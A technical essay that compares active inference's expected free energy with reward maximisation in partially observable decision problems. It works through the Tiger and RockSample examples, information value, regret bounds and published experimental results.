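A reward maximiser presses A. An agent that minimises EFE presses B, giving up a certain win to learn the position of a switch it will never use again. An agent that minimises only risk is indifferent between B and C, because both produce exactly the preferred mixture of results. The ambiguity term makes an EFE agent avoid C. So an EFE agent produces its preferred mixture of results when the randomness is in a state that it can then observe, and avoids randomness it can learn nothing from.

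### Control as inference

Like active inference, *control as inference* (also called planning as inference) turns rewards into probabilities. The designer adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step for whether the agent acted optimally. The probability of "yes" is proportional to exp(reward). The agent assumes that every answer was "yes" and infers which actions it probably took. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, contrast this with active inference, which puts the goal into the model's distribution over observations.

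An agent that infers its actions by assuming it succeeded can be too optimistic. With one step left in Tiger, the average of exp(reward) for opening a door is about 0.5 × e¹⁰, or 11,000, compared with e⁻¹, or 0.37, for listening. The agent assumes that the tiger was behind the other door, and so infers that it opened a door. A common remedy is to hold the agent's predictions about the world fixed while it infers its actions. Opening a door then scores its average reward of −45, which is worse than the −1 for listening.

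With this remedy, control as inference maximises expected reward plus a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. The agent receives this bonus even when it already knows everything about the world, so the bonus is not a reward for learning. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that the usual forms of planning as inference do not explicitly include epistemic value, and they consider this a limitation when the agent is very uncertain.

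### Does free energy minimisation imply curiosity?

Researchers often motivate expected free energy (EFE) with an argument from consistency. If an agent that minimises variational free energy has beliefs about its own future actions, it can only consistently believe that those actions will minimise free energy too. The agent does not yet know its future observations, so it has to minimise the free energy it expects.

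Millidge and colleagues reply that EFE is not the free energy an agent should expect. They keep the definition of variational free energy and average it over future observations. They call the result the *free energy of the future* (FEF):

FEF = E[ln Q(s | o, a) − ln P̃(o, s)]

EFE = E[ln Q(s | a) − ln P̃(o, s)]

P̃ is the agent's model of the future, biased by its preferences. The free energy of the future (FEF) and the expected free energy (EFE) differ only in that FEF contains the agent's belief after the observation and EFE contains its belief before it, so EFE = FEF − epistemic value. Epistemic value, which makes the agent seek information, is therefore an extra term that does not follow from FEF.

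Millidge et al. go further and conclude that FEF discourages exploration. Like ordinary free energy, FEF splits into an accuracy term and a complexity term. The complexity term is now the expected change in belief, and it has a plus sign, so an agent that minimises FEF is penalised for learning.

This conclusion depends on how we write the biased model. The EFE formula above uses P̃(o, s) = C(o) Q(s | o, a). Putting the same model into FEF cancels the two posterior beliefs and leaves −E[ln C(o)], which equals negative expected reward plus a constant. The accuracy term then contains a benefit from learning that exactly offsets the complexity cost. In Tiger, listening has an FEF of 11.000, the same as its pragmatic term alone. With exact beliefs and this model, a one-step agent that minimises FEF is therefore indifferent to information and does not avoid it, but neither version of the model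 makes the agent curious.

As an alternative, Millidge and colleagues propose the *free energy of the expected future* (FEEF). It is the KL divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants, taken over states and observations together:

FEEF = KL(Q(o, s | a) ‖ P̃(o, s))

This objective has the same epistemic term as EFE and a clear interpretation as the gap between the predicted and desired futures. It also becomes variational free energy once the observation arrives, so the agent can use one objective for both perception and planning. EFE does not have this property, and *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes discrete active inference as two separate minimisations.

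With the biased model used here, though, FEEF simplifies to risk alone. Without the ambiguity term, the agent has no reason to avoid uninformative noise. In the example with three buttons, an agent that minimises FEEF would give up a guaranteed win to press button C, which teaches it nothing. Millidge and his co-authors describe this extra preference for uncertain observations as a second exploratory term.

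*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) distinguishes between "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. Evidence objectives, such as the free energy of the future (FEF), maximise the probability of preferred outcomes. Divergence objectives, such as the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), match a predicted distribution to a desired one, which can lead the agent to seek information.

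Sajid and colleagues defend EFE on other grounds. They argue that an active inference agent values information from the start, whereas reinforcement learning should add an information bonus only if it increases long-term reward. This is a real difference between the objectives, but it doesn't explain why minimising free energy would require the epistemic term.

### Four formulations of expected free energy

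The question of where EFE comes from is harder because researchers define it in more than one way. Champion and colleagues compare four formulations and try to derive them all from a single definition:

- risk over observations plus ambiguity
- information gain and pragmatic value
- risk over states plus ambiguity, where the agent has preferences about hidden states
- entropy and expected energy, which rewards reaching a wide variety of states while favouring preferred states and observations

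The two formulations based on preferred observations are provably equal, as in the derivation above. The two based on preferred states are also equal to each other, and their value is at least as high as that of the observation-based pair. All four are equal when each observation identifies the state exactly.

The proof that connects the two pairs assumes that preferences over observations follow from preferences over states, which rules out some preferences over observations. In Tiger, the agent would hear only 85% of growls from the left even if the tiger were always there, so no preference about the tiger's position is consistent with wanting 90% of growls to come from the left. Champion et al. give a similar example in which observations are 60% accurate. Preferring one observation 80% of the time would require the two states to have "probabilities" of 2 and −1.

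Working agents can avoid this problem by having preferences over states or over observations, but not both, though this still leaves a gap in the theory. Champion and colleagues find that the state-based definition has a justification but yields only two of the four formulations. The observation-based definition yields all four, two of them only as upper bounds, but nobody has rigorously justified it.

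*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) instead derives expected free energy (EFE) from the physics of systems that follow paths of least action. Champion and his co-authors explain that the four formulations of EFE are equal in this derivation because random fluctuations are close to zero. For discrete states, this requires each state to produce a unique observation, which leaves no ambiguity. The derivation keeps the ambiguity term only so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. It is weakest for problems like Tiger, where observations are noisy and the agent has to decide how much evidence to collect.

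### Deriving it by changing the model

De Vries and colleagues keep variational free energy as the objective and change the agent's model. They add the preferences and three *epistemic priors*, which work like extra prior beliefs:

- Plans are more probable if they lead to a wide variety of states.
- States are more probable if they produce predictable observations.
- Combinations of states and observations are more probable if they would teach the agent about its model's parameters.

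The variational free energy of this enlarged model provably equals the average expected free energy (EFE) of the agent's plans plus a complexity penalty. Minimising this free energy therefore favours plans with low EFE. But the model's priors are unusual because they depend on the beliefs the agent is trying to compute.

*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) expresses the effect of the priors as entropy terms added to ordinary variational free energy. Different entropy terms give ordinary inference, reward-based planning or active inference. Nuijten and colleagues then find that planning requires both the epistemic terms and a term that penalises the agent's uncertainty about its own actions, so that it commits to a policy.

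These results allow standard inference methods to search for low-EFE plans, which can save computation. They do not show that curiosity follows from free energy minimisation, because someone must first choose the epistemic priors or the equivalent entropy terms. According to the 2026 paper, everything specific to active inference lies in that choice. This agrees with Millidge and colleagues' main point, although the assumption is now in the model instead of the objective.

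### Removing the epistemic terms

Nuijten and colleagues tested whether the epistemic terms help by running planners with different terms on three small grid worlds, for 1,000 episodes each. In every world, the agent is uncertain about part of the layout, which the model treats as an unknown parameter.

- **Frozen Lake.** The agent crosses a 4×4 grid with two hidden holes. Its sensors are less reliable for distant squares. A scan takes one step and makes all later readings almost perfect.
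- **RockSample.** Three rocks on a 4×4 grid are each good or bad with equal probability. Sampling a good rock pays 2, sampling a bad one costs 3, and leaving pays 1. Checking a rock gives one reading, which is perfect at the rock itself and 75% accurate from two squares away.
- **Wumpus World.** The agent looks for gold while avoiding four pits and a monster. It senses when a danger is adjacent but not in which direction. A scan sharpens these signals for one step only.

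| Terms in the planner's score | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, no added terms | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Reward only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk only | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| EFE without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full EFE | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, the agent learns to scan even without the novelty term. This is because scanning moves it into a lasting state in which its observations are precise, and the ambiguity term favours such states.

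In RockSample, checking a rock leaves later observations as noisy as before, so a check is useful only for what it reveals about the rock, which is novelty. A perfect reading gives 0.693 nats of information and a 75% accurate one gives 0.131, so novelty also gives the agent a reason to move closer. The full EFE planner checked rocks and collected 98.7% of the good ones, while all the other planners walked straight to the exit. Wumpus World also depends on novelty, because its scan lasts for only one step.

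Novelty may not account for the whole difference between the last two rows, because the planner without novelty is an earlier algorithm that also updates its terms differently. The risk-only planner is also a weak reference point, because in tests on Wumpus World its calculations settled on a stable answer for at most 40% of random seeds.

### Could the reward-only planner foresee what it would learn?

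The reward-only planner could not plan to use its readings. Its policies in this experiment depend only on the previous state, which in RockSample is the agent's position and does not include what the agent has learned about the rocks. The planner also holds its belief about the rocks fixed while it plans, and updates it only after a real observation. It therefore cannot represent the policy "check this rock, then sample it if the reading is good". The planner leaves because a check looks like a wasted step and sampling an unchecked rock loses 0.5 on average.

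A reward maximiser that plans over beliefs would check a rock before sampling it, even without a novelty term. A check made while standing on the rock is perfectly accurate, so checking first and sampling only if the rock is good earns 1 on average. On average 1.5 of the three rocks are good, so an agent that collects every good rock, avoids every bad one and then leaves earns 1.5 × 2 + 1 = 4. The full EFE planner's 4.01 matches this maximum within sampling error. A reward maximiser planning over beliefs could also reach it, given a long enough horizon.

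The full EFE planner has the same limited foresight, but the novelty term still makes checking attractive. After a reading, the agent updates its belief, plans again and finds that sampling a good rock is now worthwhile. The planner can overvalue repeated checks because it scores each future reading against its present belief. If the hidden position in Tiger were a fixed parameter, two planned listens would count as 0.541 nats of information, although together they would provide only 0.415.

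The RockSample result shows that novelty can compensate when a planner cannot anticipate its own learning, but it does not show an advantage over reward maximisation in general. The reward-only planner has the same limitation in Frozen Lake and Wumpus World, so its results of 54.5% and 5.5% there do not estimate how well a reward maximiser that plans over beliefs would perform.

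## When do the two choose the same actions, and what is information worth?

The reward-only planner in RockSample ignored the rocks because it could not plan to use the result of a check. An agent that can plan to use new information needs no curiosity bonus, and in Tiger we can calculate the most reward it would give up to listen. The calculation is simplest in a one-shot version, where the agent must eventually open a door, opening it ends the game, and rewards are not discounted.

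### What a growl is worth

Opening the door that looks safer is worth −45 points at first, −6.5 after one growl and about +6.7 after two that agree. Each listen costs 1 point. Suppose the agent listens until one side leads by a fixed number of growls, then opens the opposite door:

| Lead required | Average listens | Chance of the right door | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | −45.00 |
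| 1 | 1 | 85% | −7.50 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 97.0% | 3.99 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 99.5% | 5.16 |
| 4 | 5.70 | 99.9% | 4.19 |
| 5 | 7.14 | 99.98% | 2.84 |

A reward maximiser waits for a lead of three. In the version that restarts after every door, a lead of two was best because further listening delayed the next prize. Here there is only one prize, so the agent can listen longer without delaying another.

Wei uses Howard's 1966 definition of the *value of information* from decision analysis, which is the expected reward from deciding after an observation minus the expected reward from deciding now. The first growl raises the expected reward for opening a door from −45 to −6.5, so its value is 38.5 points, and listening for it takes 1 point off the reward.

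The second growl is worth nothing if the agent has to open a door straight after it. The two growls agree with probability 0.745, in which case opening a door is worth 6.7, and disagree with probability 0.255, in which case opening a door is worth −45. The average is −6.5, the same as if the agent had not listened again. The second growl never gives the agent a reason to switch doors, because it either supports the door the agent already favoured or leaves both doors equally bad.

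The second growl becomes valuable when the agent can keep listening if growls disagree. With that option, the position after one growl is worth 6.16 points instead of −6.5. An agent that plans only one observation ahead cannot account for this option, so it stops after one growl and averages −7.5 points.

The amount of information in a growl is therefore a poor guide to its value. The first growl gives 0.270 nats and the second gives 0.145, but if the agent must open a door immediately afterwards, the first is worth 38.5 points and the second is worth 0. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) gives the general rule that an agent should make one more observation, such as asking a user a clarifying question, exactly when this reduces the expected loss from the final decision by more than the observation's cost.

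Dutta and colleagues prove that this reduction equals information gain under logarithmic loss, where the agent announces a probability for each possibility and loses −ln of the probability it gave to the truth. A Tiger agent that only reported its belief, and never opened a door, would measure the value of growls in nats. For other losses the two quantities can differ. They also point out that even when the goal is only to identify something, always asking the most informative next question is not generally the best strategy over a whole conversation.

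### Solvers that expect the state to become visible

Some approximate POMDP solvers leave out the value of information. One of the simplest, QMDP, assumes the agent will see the hidden state after its next action. It calculates the best total reward from each state as if the state were visible, then averages these totals over the current belief.

QMDP assumes that the agent will know where the tiger is after its next action. In one-shot Tiger, it therefore values listening at 9, which is the 10 points for opening the right door minus 1 for listening. Opening a door at the start is worth −45, so the agent listens. It keeps listening until opening is worth more than 9, which happens once it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other. This is perfect play, but by accident, because QMDP would assume the same knowledge after an action that reveals nothing. If we add a "wait"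 action that loses half a point and reveals nothing, QMDP values it at 9.5 and the agent waits forever.

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, use Tiger to argue that such solvers fail, and state that the solvers would never listen. In their version, the agent hears perfectly, the reward is 100 for opening the safe door and 0 for opening the tiger's door, and listening subtracts 1. But their formula for these solvers assigns a value of 99 to listening and 50 to opening a door, so the agent would listen. The defensible claim is that these solvers never give an action extra value for what it will reveal.

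The second example shows the fault more clearly. A drone has to find a car on a 3×3 grid. Flying to a neighbouring square carries a penalty of 1, and reaching the car gives a reward of 100. Climbing to look over the whole grid carries a penalty of 2 and reveals where the car is. If the car's position is already known, the best route never includes climbing. A solver that assumes the position will become known anyway therefore assigns no value to the climb, and sends the drone off at low height with little chance of choosing the right direction.

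Wei finds the same fault in one version of expected free energy (EFE). If the designer writes the agent's predictions as a joint distribution over whole sequences of states, instead of a separate distribution for each step, minimising EFE becomes a QMDP calculation. The optimism then comes from the designer's choice of distribution.

### Open-loop and closed-loop planning

QMDP expects too much from future observations. *Open-loop* planning makes the opposite mistake and plans as if no later observation could change the agent's choices. *Closed-loop* planning allows for each possible observation and the action the agent would take in response. The equation given earlier for the belief MDP is closed-loop. The open-loop version replaces its average over observations with bₐ, the single belief that the agent predicts from its action alone:

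Q_open(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ V_open(bₐ)

The closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop one, because an agent can always ignore an observation and do what it would have done without it. Arora and colleagues use this argument to prove that the value of information cannot be negative.

Wei defines the value of information in a POMDP as the value of the best closed-loop policy minus that of the best open-loop plan. In one-shot Tiger, listening cannot improve a plan that fixes the door in advance, so the best open-loop plan opens a door immediately and has a value of −45. The best closed-loop policy has a value of 5.16, so the value of information is 50.16 points.

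Replanning after every observation does not help here, because the agent opens a door before it has heard anything. Replanning helped in the earlier three-step game because that agent could finish without opening a door. Listening was then the way to avoid the tiger with the smallest penalty, and the agent heard the growls as a side effect.

Epistemic value, which is meant to correct this fault by rewarding the agent for listening, is too small to do so at this scale of rewards. If one point of reward counts as one nat, the plan "listen, then open" scores −46 for its reward and 0.27 for its information, a total of −45.73. Opening at once scores −45, so an active inference agent that compares fixed plans also opens a door at random.

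### Sophisticated inference

*Sophisticated Inference*, by Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, acknowledges that most active inference agents score fixed plans, and proposes a closed-loop version. The word "sophisticated" comes from economics, where it describes having beliefs about beliefs. A sophisticated agent predicts what it would believe after each possible observation, and what it would do then.

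Its score for an action contains the score of the best action that could follow:

G(b, a) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[information gain] + Eₒ[min over a′ of G(bₐₒ, a′)]

The first two terms are the ordinary one-step EFE. The last term averages over possible observations o, assuming that after each one the agent would hold the belief bₐₒ and choose the action with the lowest G. The calculation starts at the final step and works backwards. Replacing the first two terms with reward, and minimising with maximising, gives the usual closed-loop equation for a belief MDP.

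Friston and colleagues illustrate the idea with a three-armed bandit. One of the outer arms increases the player's winnings and the other reduces them, but the player does not know which is which. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals which outer arm is better. The player cannot switch after choosing an outer arm. They argue that an agent based on Bayesian decision theory cannot decide how to play this game, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, while an active inference agent pulls the middle arm to resolve its uncertainty.

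The payoffs are equal only for sequences fixed in advance. The policy "pull the middle arm, then the arm it indicates" always ends on the better arm, so a reward maximiser that compares policies would choose it. The example illustrates the difference between open-loop and closed-loop planning, but it does not show that expected utility misses the value of information.

*Sophisticated Inference* treats Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which also plans over future beliefs, as a limiting case of its new scheme. According to the paper, the difference is that EFE also requires the agent to seek information beyond what the task needs. Whether this helps depends on what the agent must give up to get the extra information.

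The full calculation branches at every action and observation, so the algorithm prunes the tree. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) describes a version that stops following a branch when the action's probability falls below a threshold such as 1/16. The agent may then miss a preferred observation further along that branch, so it is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy.

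### When minimising expected free energy maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when the two objectives lead to the same choices. They apply the exponential conversion to states, with a scale factor β that sets how strongly the agent prefers high-reward ones. Their proofs require four conditions:

- The problem has a finite number of steps.
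- The agent knows how its actions change the state, and knows the reward function.
- Its beliefs are exact.
- β tends to infinity, so that in the limit the agent wants only the states with the highest reward.

Under these conditions, the plan with the lowest EFE also has the highest expected reward. Among plans that tie on reward, the one with the lowest EFE leads to the widest range of future states while keeping observations informative. The paper describes reaching a wide range of states as keeping options open.

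The best fixed plan can still be much worse than the best policy, as in Tiger. Da Costa and colleagues therefore also ask when active inference matches the best policy, the one that satisfies the Bellman equation (the recursive equation for value introduced earlier). The answer depends on which scheme the agent uses:

| Scheme | Horizons at which it is guaranteed to match the best policy |
|---|---|
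| Standard active inference, which scores fixed plans | 1 step |
| Sophisticated inference, without pruning | Any finite number of steps |

With one step left, no later observation can affect the choice, so a plan and a policy are the same. With more steps, the standard scheme scores later actions without requiring them to be the best ones for the state the agent reaches. The sophisticated scheme adds that requirement, and in the limit it becomes *backward induction*, which finds the best last action for every situation, then the best second-to-last action, and so on.

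As β grows, the reward part of the score grows with it while the information part stays the same size, so in the limit information can only break ties between actions that are equal on reward. The theorem shows that active inference can reproduce reward maximisation when reward dominates the score completely, so it cannot support the claim that adding epistemic value improves on reward alone.

In some problems, a finite β can be enough. With β = 1, the sophisticated agent in one-shot Tiger behaves exactly like the reward maximiser. The tiger stays behind one of two doors, so the agent can gain at most 0.693 nats of information in the whole game, which is too little to change how long it listens. The other conditions are harder to meet in practice. Da Costa and colleagues note that the published sophisticated algorithm generally uses approximate beliefs to save computation, so how closely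 it maximises reward depends on how good those approximations are.

### Wei's regret bound

Wei asks whether epistemic value can make up for the limited foresight of an open-loop planner, and compares three agents that all update their beliefs as observations arrive. The first follows the Bayes-optimal policy, the second plans open-loop for reward, and the third, which represents standard active inference, plans open-loop for reward plus information gain.

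The measure of success is *regret*, the expected reward an agent loses compared with the optimal policy. Wei proves an upper limit for each open-loop agent:

Regret of the reward-only planner ≤ A + B

Regret of the EFE planner ≤ A + B − D

with

A = ε / (1 − γ)

B = (K + 1) γ R_max I / (1 − γ)²

D = (K + 1) I / (1 − γ)

I is the average information gain per step under the optimal policy, and R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty. ε measures how much worse the optimal policy's actions look by the open-loop agent's estimates. K is an upper bound on how much more often the open-loop agents visit any combination of belief and action than the optimal policy does. Wei concludes that EFE approximates the Bayes-optimal policy because the information bonus D offsets part of the loss from ignoring future observations.

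This conclusion is stronger than the theorem. Both results are upper bounds on regret, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee less regret. An agent whose regret is at most 90 may do worse than one whose regret is at most 100.

The improvement can also be tiny. Dividing D by B gives (1 − γ) / (γR_max). With Tiger's largest penalty of 100 and a discount factor of 0.95, D is about 1/1,900 of B.

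The proof also assumes that every step provides at least 2 nats of information. Wei needs this to replace √(2x) with x, which is an upper bound only when x is at least 2. An observation cannot provide more information than there is uncertainty about the state, which in a two-state problem is at most 0.693 nats. A growl in Tiger provides at most 0.270. Gaining 2 nats even once requires at least eight possible states and eight possible observations, and doing so at every step also requires a hidden state that keeps changing unpredictably. The theorem therefore covers neither Tiger nor most of the small problems on which researchers test active inference.

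Two further assumptions favour the EFE planner. Wei assumes that the EFE planner's ε is no larger than the reward-only planner's, reasoning that seeking information should make it behave more like the optimal agent. This is plausible, but it is part of what we would want a theorem to prove. Wei also assumes that rewards are large enough that information doesn't distract the agent, which again depends on the scale of the preferences.

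The bound does not apply to sophisticated inference. A sophisticated agent already accounts for how it will use future observations, so adding information gain counts part of their benefit twice. Wei warns that this agent may collect too much information and lose reward.

With an ordinary reward function, the value of a belief is convex, so learning something leaves the agent at least as well off on average. Information gain is concave and is largest when the agent is uncertain, so an agent rewarded for resolving uncertainty can benefit when that uncertainty is restored. In the restarting version of Tiger, for example, opening a door creates another 0.693 nats of uncertainty that the agent is rewarded for resolving.

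### An information bonus with a weight of one

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, test sophisticated inference against a reward maximiser with the same beliefs and the same lookahead. A *ρ-POMDP* is a POMDP in which the reward can also depend on the agent's belief. They give every observation this value:

V(b, observe) = −cost + w × information gain + Eₒ[V of the best next action]

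With w = 0, this is ordinary closed-loop planning. With w = 1, it is the sophisticated recursion with its sign reversed, so minimising EFE is equivalent to solving a POMDP with an information bonus of weight 1. The formal result covers undiscounted problems in which gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged. X-raying a bridge meets this condition, but a test that destroys the part being tested does not. The condition also excludes cases where the agent could benefit from having its uncertainty restored.

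This equivalence allows a fair comparison, because the agents differ only in w. Cooper and Velasquez used one-shot Tiger and several other tasks:

- **Testbed.** Two hidden states with rewards of +1 and −1. An observation costs 0.1 and is 75% accurate.
- **Diagnosis.** The agent identifies one of four conditions using two kinds of test. A test costs 1 and is 80% accurate, a correct answer pays 10 and a wrong one costs 50.
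- **Bandit.** One of four arms pays 10 and the others pay 1. Inspecting an arm costs 0.5 and is 80% accurate.
- **Tileworld.** A target is hidden in one square of a grid. Each scan reports which half of the grid contains it, with 80% accuracy. The costs and rewards are the same as in Diagnosis.
- **RockSample[7,8].** A 7×7 grid contains eight rocks. Good rocks pay 10, bad ones cost 10, and leaving pays 10.
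- **Inspection.** The agent moves between 8 or 16 components and decides which are faulty. Missing a fault costs 50.

| Task | Success, reward only | Success, EFE | Reward, reward only | Reward, EFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 99.5% | 99.5% | 5.15 | 5.23 |
| Testbed | 90.5% | 97.1% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Diagnosis | 89.2% | 97.1% | −2.37 | −1.50 |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 87.3% | 5.65 | 6.27 |
| Tileworld, 8×8 | 2.5% | 66.5% | – | – |
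| RockSample[7,8] | – | – | 11.75 | 19.57 |
| Inspection, 8 components | 73.0% | 87.9% | −17.85 | −20.60 |
| Inspection, 16 components | 78.2% | 86.1% | −46.09 | −45.71 |

For Inspection, "success" means the share of components diagnosed correctly.

The tie on Tiger matches the earlier calculation. Both agents planned six steps ahead, which was far enough for the reward-only planner to account for the value of listening. It listened 4.28 times on average and the EFE agent 4.22 times, close to the 4.24 expected when both wait for a lead of three.

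### Why the reward-only planner failed on Tileworld

The largest difference in success is on the 8×8 Tileworld, where both agents looked only two steps ahead. In an appendix covering an earlier run, Cooper and Velasquez report that the reward-only planner never scanned. It simply guessed, and a guess is right one time in 64. The task's rewards explain why:

| Scans before guessing | Chance of finding the target | Gain in expected reward | Cost of scanning |
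|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.46 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.90 | 3 |
| 4 | 10.2% | 5.21 | 4 |

Over two steps, scanning loses more reward than it gains. A reward maximiser that looked four scans ahead would start scanning without any bonus. The jump from 2.5% to 66.5% therefore measures how well an information bonus substitutes for planning further ahead. The bonus is useful when deeper planning takes too much computation, but the jump does not show that reward maximisation undervalues information.

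The margin is also very narrow. Before counting the value of information, two scans lose 0.54 points more than they gain. On the published settings, they provide 0.39 nats of information, which would still leave scanning 0.15 short of being worthwhile. The same information is 0.56 bits, just enough to make scanning worthwhile. The paper specifies nats and describes the difference between nats and bits as practically irrelevant, but the reported result may depend on which logarithm the code uses, or on some other detail of the implementation.

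Limited foresight probably explains much of the RockSample result too. The reward-only planner collected 0.45 good rocks per game and the EFE agent 2.15. An agent that sampled every rock without checking collected 3.5, so even the EFE agent left many behind. Planning with a weight of 5 scored 20.82, against 19.57 for EFE. On a larger version with 11 rocks, where the planners looked only two steps ahead, EFE and reward-only planning both scored 13.64.

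The experiments also include POMCP, a standard planner that simulates many possible futures. It did worse than EFE on most tasks, with 89.3% success on Tiger. But the version tested chose observations at random in its simulations, and Cooper and Velasquez acknowledge that better-informed simulations would narrow the gap. They do not claim to outperform the best POMDP solvers.

### Where the bonus reduced reward

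On the eight-component Inspection task, EFE diagnosed more components correctly than reward-only planning but earned 2.75 points less. Cooper and Velasquez call this the best trade-off between reward and accuracy. But if the rewards already reflect how much accuracy matters, EFE did worse. On 16 components, the difference in reward was not statistically significant, and planning with a weight of 5 earned more than either method.

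On the two-state testbed, EFE planning used 5.55 observations per game, against 3.22 for reward-only planning. Its success rate was 6.6 percentage points higher, but its reward was lower, at 0.39 against 0.49. A wrong answer lost only 1 point, so the extra successes did not make up for the reward lost by observing more.

Discounting removed EFE's advantage on other tasks. With a discount factor of 0.90, EFE's success rate on Diagnosis was 86.4%, compared with 88.0% for reward-only planning, and its reward was also lower. On Bandit, EFE fell behind by 4.8 percentage points. Cooper and Velasquez conclude that EFE needs a discount factor of at least 0.99 to outperform reward-only planning on these tasks.

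The bonus also did not help when information came as a by-product of movement. In a 7×7 navigation task, each move told the agent roughly how close it was to a hidden goal. An agent that headed for the goal's most probable location succeeded 68.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the EFE agent.

The broadest test used 100 randomly generated two-state problems, with observations between 55% and 95% accurate and a wide range of costs and penalties. Cooper and Velasquez counted a weight of 1 as near-optimal if its reward was within 5% or 0.5 points of the best weight's, whichever margin was larger. It was near-optimal in 9% of problems with a one-step horizon, 22% with two steps and 32% with three. The trend supports their view that a weight of 1 becomes more suitable as the planning horizon grows, but at three steps a different weight was still clearly better in about two-thirds of the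 problems.

### Does the weight need no tuning?

Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference removes the need to tune the weight on the information bonus. They reason that both parts of expected free energy come from one formula and are in nats, so the weight has to be 1. They offer some practical support from a comparison across four tasks. Weights chosen to maximise success on one task often did badly on another, while a weight of 1 gave good rewards on all four.

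The baseline in that comparison favours EFE because Cooper and Velasquez compared reward using the competing weights that were best for success, which were between 20 and 100. The weights that gave the most reward were 0.5 or 1 on all five tasks for which they list them. A designer who tuned for reward would therefore have chosen a weight close to EFE's.

They also derive a formula for the smallest weight at which a one-step planner would observe before deciding. This minimum is negative when a wrong decision carries a very large penalty. They take that as evidence that a weight of 1 is suitable, but a weight of zero is also enough, because the task, like Tiger, makes observation worthwhile without a bonus.

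The bigger problem is the unit of reward. Cooper and Velasquez put rewards directly into the score instead of converting them into a preference distribution, which they say avoids a hidden form of tuning. But adding points to nats still fixes the exchange rate at one point per nat, as the exponential conversion did. If we divide every reward and cost by 100, a reward maximiser still waits for a lead of three. The EFE agents behave differently:

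| Rewards divided by | EFE agent that scores fixed plans | Sophisticated EFE agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens at once: −45.00 | Lead of 3: 5.16 |
| 10 | Lead of 2: 3.99 | Lead of 3: 5.16 |
| 100 | Lead of 3: 5.16 | Lead of 4: 4.19 |
| 1,000 | Lead of 5: 2.84 | Lead of 5: 2.84 |

The results are in the original points. Both agents replan after every growl, and opening a door earns no information bonus, as in Cooper and Velasquez's experiments.

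With the original rewards, waiting for a lead of four instead of three lowers the sophisticated agent's reward by 0.97 points and gains 0.026 nats of information, so the agent stops at three. Dividing the rewards by 100 reduces the loss to 0.0097 but leaves the information gain at 0.026, so the agent waits for a lead of four. It then listens 5.70 times on average instead of 4.24 and loses almost a fifth of its reward. The agent makes this switch once we divide the rewards by more than about 37.

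Dividing the rewards by 100 has the same effect as keeping them and setting w to 100. Cooper and Velasquez ran Tiger with that weight and got an average reward of 4.13, close to the 4.19 in the table, compared with 5.02 at a weight of 1. Their experiment therefore shows the over-listening that a change of units would cause. If w is fixed at 1, the same choice still has to be made when setting the scale of the preferences.

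The column for fixed plans supports the idea behind Wei's bound, even though the theorem does not cover Tiger. With the original rewards, the information bonus is too small to matter. When the rewards are divided by 100, the bonus fully makes up for the agent's inability to plan around future growls, and the agent earns the maximum 5.16. When they are divided by 1,000, the bonus is too large. Dividing by 100 also makes the sophisticated agent listen too much, so no single scale is right for every active inference agent.

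Wei shows that scaling the rewards by λ gives the information bonus a weight of 1/λ, and advises choosing λ so that total reward outweighs total information.

Other recent work on active inference treats the weight as an explicit choice. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) estimates a local exchange rate between information and lost reward, and adjusts the weight as the agent learns. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves limits on regret when the weight is large enough. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that a fixed weight can make regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes when agents must also learn how their environment works.

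## What happened when both were run on the same small task?

Sajid and colleagues tested both frameworks on a version of FrozenLake, a game from OpenAI's Gym collection of test environments. As far as they knew, nobody had compared discrete active inference with reinforcement learning on a Gym task before. All the main agents did well while the goal stayed in one place. When the goal moved, the active inference agent did far better than the others.

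### The lake and the five agents

The lake is a 3×3 grid, with squares numbered from 1 in the top left to 9 in the bottom right. The agent starts on square 1 and moves up, down, left or right. The goal is a frisbee on square 6 or 8, and a hole is on the other square. Both squares are three moves from the start, and the agent cannot leave either once there. An *episode*, meaning one run of the game, lasts at most 15 moves. Reaching the frisbee scores 100 and anything else scores 0.

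The agent always knows which square it is on. The only thing hidden from it is whether the frisbee is on square 6 or square 8, and it can find out only by stepping onto one of them.

- **Active inference.** The generative model has two hidden variables: the agent's position and a *context*, which says which way round the goal and hole are. The agent starts with a belief of 50% in each context and is almost certain of everything else in the model. Its preferences are +4 nats for the goal's outcome and −4 for the hole's, which makes the goal's outcome e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable.
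- **Active inference without preferences.** This agent has the same model but no preference between outcomes.
- **Bayesian reinforcement learning.** The agent keeps counts of where its moves lead and where it finds reward. It draws 50 possible models from the resulting beliefs, solves each one, and acts on the average of the solutions.
- **Q-learning with constant exploration.** The agent moves at random 10% of the time.
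- **Q-learning with decaying exploration.** The agent starts by moving entirely at random and gradually stops doing so.

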